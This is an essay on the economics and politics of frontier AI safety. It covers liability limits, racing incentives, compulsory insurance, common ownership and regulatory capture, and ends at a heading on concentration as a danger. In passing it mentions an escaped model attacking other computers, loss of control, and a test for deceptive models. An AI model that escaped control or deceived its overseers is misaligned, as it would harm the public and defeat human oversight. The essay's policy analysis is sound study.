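*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Shavell's industrial example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, which could cause billions in damage. The utility may build the plant even if it isn't worth the risk, and may then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with assets.

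The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $20 trillion harm by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $200 billion to society, $30 billion to a company able to pay $3 trillion, and $1 billion to a company able to pay $100 billion. If it costs $10 billion, only the larger company will buy it. If it costs $50 billion, neither will, although the benefit to society would be four times the cost. In this example, the larger company's incentive is thirty times the smaller one's but still leaves out 85% of the benefit to society.

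Size may make no difference for a smaller accident. Both companies could pay for $20 billion of damage, so both have the full incentive to prevent it. Trout uses $20 billion as a test because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on 2025 figures, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid that much, while many start-ups could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have depended on whether their investors put in more money. Anthropic could now pay with the cash it holds.

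A diversified company would be better able to compensate victims of an AI disaster than a specialist with the same market value. The specialist's value depends on what investors expect from AI, so a disaster could wipe out much of it just as victims' claims arrive. Amazon would still have its warehouses, and Microsoft would still have its software customers. If a specialist went bankrupt, victims would also have to share its remaining assets with other creditors, including the companies it had promised to pay for computing power.

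A company's incentive to take precautions also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of the $20 trillion harm from 6% to 5%, and courts require it. Under a negligence rule, the $3 trillion company has an expected liability of $180 billion without the precaution and none with it, so it would pay up to $180 billion for the precaution, six times as much as under strict liability. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can therefore lead companies to take full care even when they could not pay for the whole harm.

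A negligence rule only works this well if courts know what care to require. Trout notes that courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If the industry consists of three companies, courts will be judging those companies against their own practices.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyzes a rule that would turn the preference for rich companies into law by barring anyone without a certain level of assets from a dangerous activity. The rule keeps out the people who would take the least care and have the least reason to stay out voluntarily. It also keeps out some people with few assets whose activity is worth the risk, so in Shavell's model the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. It doesn't make those who qualify more careful. A rule that only trillion-dollar companies may build frontier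 AI would exclude the $100 billion company, but the $3 trillion company would still take into account only 15% of a $20 trillion harm.

Liability adds nothing to the incentive to avoid extinction, because no court could collect damages afterward. A large company's owners would lose their lives as well as their wealth, but so would the founder of a start-up with $10 million in the bank, and it is hard to see why the head of a conglomerate should fear extinction more. Liability might still help indirectly, since the precautions that prevent lesser disasters may also prevent extinction. Trout expects them to, as long as the two kinds of risk are correlated.

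### Larger stakes in a race

A company has reason to protect its own wealth even without the threat of legal liability. If a catastrophe would destroy everything it owns, a richer company loses more, whoever caused the catastrophe. Gan's formula for the racing hurdle, Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB), shows how much this could matter. Π is the prize, and B is what each developer has at stake besides the prize. A larger B makes the prize a smaller part of what a developer could lose.

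The table is a new calculation from this formula, not a result in Gan's paper. It changes only B, keeping three developers and Gan's other values. Where it gives a range of probabilities, the ends come from the nearest cases Gan reports.

| What each developer has at stake besides the prize | Prize's share of everything at stake | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
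| B | 50% | 8.3 | 75% |
| 2B | 33% | 5.8 | 53–66% |
| 10B | 9% | 2.1 | 12–33% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.75 | 12% |

Removing one of the three developers lowers the hurdle to 5.0%. Doubling every developer's stake lowers it by slightly less, and a tenfold increase lowers it by much more. This is good support for the idea that rich companies race less, but only if the prize stays the same size. If a company with twice the assets can also earn twice as much from winning, its hurdle is still 8.3%.

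The hurdle never falls below 0.75%, however large the stakes become. That is three times the level under a common rule, because even with nothing left to race for, each developer takes into account only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.

The floor depends on an assumption that fits specialized companies better than conglomerates. Gan assumes a developer receives B when it reaches the end of the takeoff period, so a larger B also gives the developer a reason to get there sooner. But Google's advertising business earns money now, however long AI takes. If nine-tenths of the tenfold stake were of this kind, the hurdle would be about 1.5% instead of 2.1%, and with enough outside wealth it could drop below 0.75%. The standard formula may therefore understate how patient a diversified company would be.

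A bigger problem is that the formula assumes all firms have the same stake and move at the same speed. In reality, conglomerates compete with specialists. A conglomerate with a great deal to lose might slow down, but its competitors would have the same reasons to hurry as before. In Gan's calculation, when one of three developers limits research on stronger models to 5% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 44%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. If all three accepted the limit, the probability would fall to 40%.

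Richer competitors may even respond to a rival's slowdown by speeding up. When one developer slows a little, the others have a better chance of the prize. They then have more to protect, but they are also closer to an even contest with each other, in which a month's lead is worth more. Gan finds that the second effect is stronger, so the others speed up, if the prize is smaller than N(N−2) times B, where N is the number of developers and B is each one's stake. For three developers, that threshold is 3B. At Gan's values the prize is exactly 3B, so the two effects cancel. If everyone's stake doubled, a small slowdown by one developer would make the other two go faster.

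### Damage to other brands

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice under the Google name might make people hesitate to use Google's other products. A company that sells only a chatbot has no other products to put at risk, though it would lose its whole business if its customers left.

A company's reputation suffers mainly from faults that customers notice. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm outsiders. Stopping a model from inventing facts improves the product and wins business, so competition encourages developers to invest in it. A developer gets little credit for making an escaped model less likely to attack other people's computers, because customers can't tell when a rare event has been prevented. Trout therefore expects the market to take care of many everyday faults but neglect catastrophes. A company with more brands at risk has more reason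 to avoid embarrassment, but not necessarily more reason to avoid catastrophe.

A large enough accident would damage the reputation of every AI developer. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators and the public turned against the whole industry, and plant owners came to see that they were "hostages of each other", in a phrase Trout quotes. A careless company bears only part of the harm from such a backlash, and its competitors bear the rest. With fewer companies, each would bear a larger share, which is a modest argument for concentration.

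But a company can also protect its reputation by keeping quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so it owns part of the developer and part of almost everything the developer might harm. The precaution described earlier costs $50 billion and cuts the chance of a $20 trillion harm by one percentage point. The $3 trillion company refuses it, because it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $30 billion. Suppose a fund owns 1% of that company and 1% of every other listed company, and half the harm would fall on listed companies. The fund should want the company to buy the precaution, because the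 fund's share of the cost is $500 million and its share of the expected benefit is $1 billion.

Owners with shares in several developers also have less reason to want any of them to win. Economists describe this common ownership with a weight, λ (lambda), that says how much a manager values a dollar of a competitor's profit compared with a dollar of their own company's. At 0 the manager cares only about their own company, and at 1 they treat all the companies as one. Putting λ into Gan's model, which again goes beyond what Gan calculates, changes the racing hurdle to

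[Nr + (1−λ)κ(N−1)π] / [1 + λ(N−1)],

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The top line shrinks because taking the prize from a competitor no longer counts as pure gain. The bottom line grows because the manager now counts some of what a catastrophe would cost the competitors. With three developers and Gan's values, the hurdle falls from 8.3% at λ = 0 to 4.3% at 0.25 and 2.3% at 0.5. At 1 it is 0.25%, as under a common rule. Quite moderate common ownership could therefore slow a race considerably, if managers acted on it.

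It isn't clear that they would. Economists disagree about whether index funds influence managers in this way. Funds compete largely on low fees, which leaves little money for supervising safety research. Founders with special voting shares have long been able to outvote other investors at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Anthropic's co-founders have a similar arrangement. An investor who owns the whole market would also share in whatever AI adds to other companies' profits, which is a reason to want AI sooner. And people who own no shares would suffer much of the harm from any catastrophe.

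Stakes that developers hold in each other are easier to connect to decisions, because the company that owns the shares also chooses how fast to develop AI. If Google, Anthropic and one other developer were equal in size and speed, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would lower Google's hurdle from 8.3% to about 6.8%. But such stakes also weaken competition for customers, which gives competition authorities a reason to object to them.

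### How size can make a company bolder

The size of a corporate group doesn't show how much a court could reach, because the law generally treats a subsidiary as a separate company. The parent can lose what it has invested but doesn't owe the subsidiary's debts. Suppose the $3 trillion company moves its AI work into a subsidiary with $50 billion in assets. If courts respect the separation, victims can collect at most $50 billion, and the company now values the precaution at $500 million, half as much as the independent $100 billion developer does. Courts sometimes hold a parent responsible, especially if it directed the harmful conduct, so a company that trains its models in-house and gives the subsidiary responsibility only on paper may still be liable.

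Investing in another developer works in much the same way. If Anthropic caused a disaster, Google and Amazon could lose their stakes in it and its business, but as shareholders they would not normally have to pay the victims. Large technology companies can thus profit from frontier AI while most of their wealth stays out of the victims' reach. Anyone who wants that wealth to act as a deterrent should prefer that these companies build the models themselves.

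A large company may also have less to fear from an accident because it expects the government to rescue it. Governments find it hard to let an essential company fail or to leave victims without relief. Trout thinks this danger is growing as officials come to see AI as vital to security and the economy. But Trout's quick look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that the companies responsible received little charity. After an AI disaster, an angry public might demand harsh regulation instead of a bailout.

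The strongest objection to the case for conglomerates is that AI may threaten the businesses that are supposed to make them patient. Much of Google's advertising appears beside search results, and people can ask a chatbot instead of searching. The New York Times reported in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, that the chatbot was a "code red" for Google's search business.

Under Gan's formula, three developers with stakes of 10B each had a hurdle of 2.1%. If the two losers of the race also lost half of their stakes because the winner's AI replaced their older products, each developer would have 8B that depends on winning (the 3B prize plus the 5B it could lose) and only 5B that is safe. The hurdle would rise to about 6.0%, which would remove most of the benefit of being ten times richer.

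Wealth therefore makes a company patient only if the company would lose it in a catastrophe but keep it if a competitor won. Amazon's warehouses probably qualify. Google's search advertising may not, because a winning competitor could take that business. It would be a mistake to count it as a reason for Google to wait.

### Insurance in place of size

If small companies are careless because they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, a government could make them buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only $1,000, and reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $100. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000 and the same reduction in risk lowers it by $500, which gives them more reason to be careful even though they are no richer.

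An insurer can lower the premium for extra care only if it can see that care. If it can't, customers pay the same premium however careful they are, and the insurer bears the loss, so they may take less care than before. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance may then be worse than requiring a minimum level of assets. *Acting with AI* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, raises the same concern and argues that insurance needs to be combined with liability rules that depend on checking how a system behaves.

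Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, recommends compulsory catastrophe insurance for the few developers at the frontier. Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, which could not exclude the disasters that policies normally leave out, such as attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6–10% of the amount insured, but that there would probably be no market much beyond $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers refused.

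The proposal applies to conglomerates as well as start-ups. Many large companies insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary whose only customer is its parent, but Trout would not let a captive satisfy the requirement. A conglomerate could pay a $2 billion claim without help, but Trout still wants an outsider to inspect it, because large assets don't remove overconfidence, competitive pressure or the temptation to let others pay for safety research. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but it carries some weight because Trout's earlier work treated the inability to pay as the main problem.

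The price of the insurance would hardly change anyone's plans. At 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, a little more than Anthropic takes in on an average day. The insurer also has a limited incentive to reduce the risk. Cutting the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $200 billion to society, but an insurer that owes at most $2 billion saves only $20 million. Most of the benefit would have to come from inspections and the conditions the insurer sets.

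The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do this. They note that cyber insurers have struggled to tell which customers are safer, and they expect AI to be just as difficult. Trout accepts that pricing each company's risk will be hard but replies that insurers can refuse cover to a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with customers who let staff log in with only a password. Insurers can also charge more for wider use of a model, which would at least discourage reckless expansion. A mutual could borrow engineers from the developers, who have nearly all the expertise.

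*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a mutual for frontier developers, along with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. It suggests that if a company causes more harm than it can pay for, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. That would give every developer a direct interest in the others' safety, much as common ownership might. American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975, under which they all contribute after a major accident. But according to Trout, they formed a mutual and began policing each other effectively only after Three Mile Island, when they started paying premiums in advance.

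Even so, the $20 billion that commercial insurers might cover is a thousandth of a $20 trillion catastrophe. Trout has suggested that the government insure the rest and charge developers according to their risk. For an existential catastrophe, the payments would in effect be a tax on risk, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Such a tax would need legislation, and the companies that would pay it are among those best placed to influence legislators.

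## Whether political influence strengthens safety rules or weakens them

A tax on catastrophic risk would need a legislature to pass it, and so would a common rule limiting every developer's pace. In Gan's model, this rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A cautious company can't achieve much by slowing down alone, but it might persuade legislators to slow everyone down. Money, expertise and access to officials improve its chances, though it could also use them to block the law.

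The effect of political influence on the risk of catastrophe therefore depends on whether companies want stronger or weaker safety rules, and economists have given good reasons to expect either.

### Why a company might ask for strict rules

On Gan's numbers, even a purely selfish developer should want a common rule. Each of three evenly matched developers has a one in three chance of the prize, which gives it a stake of 2B that it collects only if no catastrophe comes first. In the race, it has a 25% chance of collecting after 18 months, which is worth about 0.48B today at Gan's discount rate. Under the common rule, it has a 94% chance of collecting after 69 months, worth about 1.58B today. The rule more than triples the developer's expected value (a new calculation from Gan's figures), and no developer falls behind because all slow down equally. A developer that thinks AI is fairly safe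 would gain much less.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. A suitable minimum applied to both companies works as a commitment device and can leave both better off than they would be with no rule.

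A company may also want a rule because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the company. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When production becomes more expensive for the small firms, they sell less, so the price rises and the dominant firm earns more on each sale. A mandatory product standard can raise the small firms' costs at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they stay in business, whereas cutting prices to bankrupt them means losing money now in the hope of profits later.

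If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

ΔMC / [1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ)],

where ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's cost of making one more unit and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The two elasticities, ε and εₛ, measure how strongly buyers and the fringe respond to price. The standard is profitable for the dominant firm if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

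Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, the elasticity of demand (ε) is 1 and the elasticity of the fringe's supply (εₛ) is 2. A standard that adds $10 a unit to the fringe's costs raises the price by $5, so the dominant firm gains as long as the standard costs it less than $5 a unit. If the dominant firm had 90% of the market, the price would rise by only $1.67, because the fringe would be too small to affect it much.

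Market concentration weakens one motive companies have for supporting strict safety rules, which is to burden their competitors. A sole developer would have this motive only toward companies that might enter the market later.

Mandatory safety testing is a plausible way to raise rivals' costs because much of the cost is fixed. If a law required $50 million of testing a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million would pay 25%. A developer that already did the required testing would pay nothing extra and would no longer have to worry that a competitor could skip the tests and release first.

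Regulators may respond to a careful company by requiring more of it. In Puller's (2006) model, a company that develops a cleaner technology may persuade the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises its rivals' costs. But the company must also meet the tighter standard, so it sometimes does better by holding the innovation back. An AI developer that found a reliable test for deceptive models would face a similar choice. It could publish the test and hope regulators required every developer to use it, or withhold it in case its own models failed.

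In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalls reviewing proposed regulations for the US government and discovering that industry did not always oppose the costly ones. Some companies even feared that the reviewers would get rid of these rules. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close that day.

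R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the idea to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is useful, but the bootleggers' support doesn't show that the law is bad, since people might still drink less on Sundays. DuPont, for example, eventually supported the treaty that restricted its own ozone-depleting chemicals. Bootleggers, who ignore the closing law, are also an odd model for AI developers. A developer that asks the government to test its own models is more like a bar owner who asks for Sunday closing. That owner would be like a bootlegger if an exemption let the bar stay open.

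Such coalitions can still produce inefficient rules. Yandle explains that regulators like simple, uniform rules because these are easy to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. American regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a single target for each plant would have controlled pollution just as well at much lower cost.

### Why companies might weaken the rules instead

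Economists who study regulatory capture are usually less hopeful. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favorable rule can be worth a lot to a few companies while costing each member of the public too little to notice, so the companies hire lobbyists and few people oppose them.

Lax rules on catastrophic risk fit this pattern unusually well. In the earlier example, releasing a model early earned its developer $2 billion and caused an expected harm of $10 billion, which averages $1.25 for each of the world's 8 billion people. Hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $1.25, and most of those people can't vote in the developer's country.

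Concentration should make developers lobby harder against safety laws, for the same reason it was supposed to make them safer. A developer with a larger share of the industry bears more of the loss from a catastrophe, but it also gains more from defeating a safety law. If defeating a law is worth $10 billion to the industry, each of ten equal developers would pay at most $1 billion toward the campaign and would rather let the others pay, while a sole developer would pay up to $10 billion.

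The writer Cory Doctorow adds that when an industry is concentrated in five companies, they can agree on what to lobby for and what to tell officials more easily than hundreds of companies could. Hundreds of companies have conflicting interests and contradict each other, so officials can learn from one company what another has left out.

Officials also depend on companies for technical knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and in AI many of those people work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption, because an honest official who hears mostly from AI engineers may come to see the problem as they do. The same paper warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors,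 teachers and others who have influence of their own. These groups might push a regulator to be strict about AI in their professions, which would do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Rules that are too lax and rules that keep others out

Regulatory capture can leave a rule too weak to prevent a catastrophe, or it can produce a strict rule that protects established companies from competition. Both harm the public, but they have opposite effects on catastrophic risk.

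By Gan's figures, a 5% limit on research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 35 percentage points if it binds all three developers but by only 10 if it binds one. A loophole that exempted the other two could therefore remove most of the benefit.

A strict rule that shut out competitors might lower the risk, but probably not by much, since going from four developers to three makes little difference in the same model. An expensive license would mostly exclude companies that are nowhere near the frontier, and removing them wouldn't slow the race. A law could also raise prices for customers without making anyone safer, for example by requiring hundreds of pages of paperwork that nobody uses.

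In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) warns that powerful organizations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, entrench their position and put up barriers to smaller developers. Metcalf reviews several proposals for preventing this and finds them inadequate. Because Metcalf is arguing for caution, the paper is better evidence that exclusionary capture could happen than that it is common.

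A rule can also target the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* reports that a weak standard that applies only to the companies that adapt a general-purpose system can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. A plausible reason is that the original developer leaves safety to the companies downstream. Frontier developers would save money if the law regulated only the uses of AI, so such a law could be a result of regulatory capture.

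### What researchers have found

The best evidence on whether industry pushes for stronger or weaker safety rules comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes lobbying that improves a law and bad laws that companies didn't influence.

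Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what the industry wanted, then showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
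|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as funding that shapes research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
| Status, or officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of those played it down. One thought AI developers were not yet interested in regulatory barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

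The first of those reasons is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have large businesses to protect. The second has held up better, because a company that can raise a billion dollars for a training run can probably afford the paperwork that safety rules require.

The interviews show how informed people saw the industry in early 2024, before any of the laws in question had taken effect. There were only seventeen interviews, and showing people a list may have prompted them to mention what was on it. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had.

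A former congressional staffer thought companies trying to influence policy preferred to fight over technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the companies know the figures much better and can always produce more of them. A policy expert at a British think tank said this also turns a political question in which many groups have a stake into a matter for specialists. Wei and colleagues note that this can sideline civil society groups.

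In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) developed a list of 27 capture mechanisms, from lobbying to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had assembled and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three periods of international AI negotiations.

That number is weak evidence of how much capture there is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the result depends heavily on the choice of articles. Two people labeled each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on.

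The list is also much broader than Wei and colleagues' definition. The most common mechanism outside public messaging was disregarding existing laws, on matters such as privacy and copyright. A company that breaks copyright law has not captured the regulator by doing so. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any of the mechanisms caused a particular policy.

The most frequent argument on their list was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Both are arguments for less regulation, whereas a campaign to exclude competitors would be more likely to emphasize danger and the need for qualified developers. This fits what Wei and colleagues heard, although companies might make exclusionary arguments in private, where reporters wouldn't hear them.

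### Safety research as a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies can use safety work to weaken a law without denying that AI is dangerous. Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to justify voluntary commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they describe the science of testing as too young for binding rules. Governments then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary commitments look more credible.

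OpenAI used the argument in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Anthropic used it in 2024 on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the science was young and that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

Yew and Judge also describe how Google got much of what it wanted in the European Union's AI Act. In response to an early draft, Google asked legislators to exclude open-source software. The final act exempts open-source AI systems, except for prohibited uses, high-risk uses and some uses that are subject to transparency requirements. Meta could benefit from a loose definition of open source, because it applies the term to its Llama models and many people dispute that label.

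Yew and Judge do not argue that safety tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith. They also do not show that Europe would have chosen differently without Google's request, since many people with no stake in Google wanted the same exemption. The argument that testing is immature may have been true in 2024. A better way to judge that argument is to see whether the companies changed their position as the science improved.

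### What developers asked for

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut models down, and it would have exposed them to legal action if they failed to take reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York enacted the similar RAISE Act.

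The table summarizes what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in their letters and public statements.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Asked for less enforcement before harm occurs, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it and called for federal rules instead |
| SB 53 | Supported it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead |
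| RAISE Act | Supported it | Welcomed its signing but preferred a national standard |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws and asked for a federal transparency standard | Asked the White House to relieve developers of state laws in return for voluntary cooperation |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for exceptions throughout the bill for open-source models, according to Yew and Judge.

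Anthropic's part in SB 1047 supports both theories of influence. The company helped weaken the bill by persuading legislators to drop some of the enforcement allowed before a disaster. It then gave the weaker bill cautious support, while its largest competitors wanted no bill. The governor vetoed the bill, and whether Anthropic's involvement made a catastrophe less likely depends on what would have happened without the changes.

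The RAISE Act became weaker too. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set a maximum penalty of $30 million for repeat violations. Companies then lobbied for changes, and the version that emerged when the governor signed the bill in December had a maximum of $3 million. Neither figure is much of a deterrent for a company worth a trillion dollars, so the law is useful mostly for the information it produces.

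The fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws, known as preemption, was more one-sided. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Singularity Weblog's *Above the Law* recounts that in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with burdensome ones.

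A single national standard could be stricter than any state law, and it would avoid fifty sets of paperwork. But banning state laws without setting a federal standard would only remove rules. Of the positions large developers have taken, support for such a ban is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that influential companies will seek a common rule.

These disagreements are also evidence against Doctorow's claim, at least for now. The industry is highly concentrated, yet its leading companies have disagreed on nearly every major bill. Trade associations are a partial exception. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally lobbied against regulation of general-purpose AI and that large companies had more say in them. They also said that officials often deferred to what looked like an industry consensus.

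### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the risks had become clear enough to go beyond transparency. The essay proposes rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Any model above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

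This is what one would hope to see from a company that had called for patience while the science was young. It goes well beyond SB 53, and it would apply to Anthropic's own models. But it falls short of the common rule in Gan's model because it controls which AI models a company may release, while the race Gan describes is over how much computing power goes into research on the next AI model. A company could keep developing stronger models internally while it waited for approval. The tests for automated research might eventually limit this, depending on when they were run and what happened if a model failed.

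Critics accuse Anthropic of using such proposals to block competitors. The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI. He accused Anthropic of frightening people as part of a strategy of regulatory capture and of harming start-ups through state regulation.

Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supported were aimed at companies like Anthropic. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company has little reason to want fewer of them.

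The reply is convincing about small start-ups but less complete about well-funded competitors, especially those that publish their models for anyone to download. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A power to reverse releases would therefore be much harder for open developers to comply with, and their free models compete with Anthropic's paid ones. A dangerous model is also worse if it is open, because nobody can undo its release. Commercial motive and the safety argument both favor the rule, as with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, so we can't judge the rule by the motive.

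Opponents of regulation have commercial motives too. Venture capital firms own shares in companies that would have to comply, and Meta benefits from exemptions for open models. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture because the accusers, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, seem to be serving their own interests.

### Lobbying and campaign money

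Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites an article by the consumer group Public Citizen reporting that one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI by February 2026. In 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

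The gap suggests that large diversified companies have more political influence than specialists, although Meta lobbies about many things besides AI. This is a problem for anyone who wants both strict rules and frontier AI inside conglomerates, since the large developer that has most consistently supported state safety laws is a specialist.

Some campaign money is aimed at AI policy. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch a political group called Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes what it regards as excessive state regulation, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta started its own political groups. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

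The AI industry's campaign groups had more money than groups favoring safety rules in the November 2026 midterm elections, but Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and the safety groups did well. It found little sign that AI as an issue decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so a good year for Democrats may explain the results better than either side's spending. Money can still influence legislators who never face a well-funded opponent, because they know that one could appear.

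### How to judge a company's support for a rule

Motives are hard to observe, and companies usually have several. The text of a proposal is easier to check.

Exempting companies too small to build a frontier model from safety rules reduces safety only slightly and makes exclusionary capture less likely. Exempting a frontier developer is much more worrying. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees brought up Mistral, a French developer. Its adviser Cédric O, a former government minister, lobbied for a provision in the European AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some of the Act's requirements.

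It also matters who writes the standard and checks that companies meet it. A law that turns a company's existing safety framework into the legal standard requires nothing new of that company and may force its competitors to catch up. One interviewee suspected that this was why some large companies supported regulation. Such a law could still improve safety if the framework was good, but it would not make the company that wrote the framework more careful.

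Under Amodei's proposal, the tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Private testers might find it easier to hire experts and keep up with the technology. But if developers choose and pay them, they may be lenient, as credit rating agencies were with the banks whose bonds they rated. Yew and Judge make this comparison about existing testing. They also cite reporting that Britain's AI Security Institute often keeps both its results and the companies' responses private, so government testing doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much either.

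The most demanding test is whether a company supports the rules that would most hurt its own business. Anthropic supported disclosure, but it already published most of what SB 53 requires, so it had little to change. Mandatory testing could cost it more, since a failed test could keep a major model off the market. A limit on the pace of development would probably cost even more for a company whose revenue has grown more than twelvefold in a year. Amodei writes that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, but does not propose them yet. Stronger evidence would be a developer spending money and political capital to pass a specific bill that would delay its own next model.

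## The case that concentration is itself a danger

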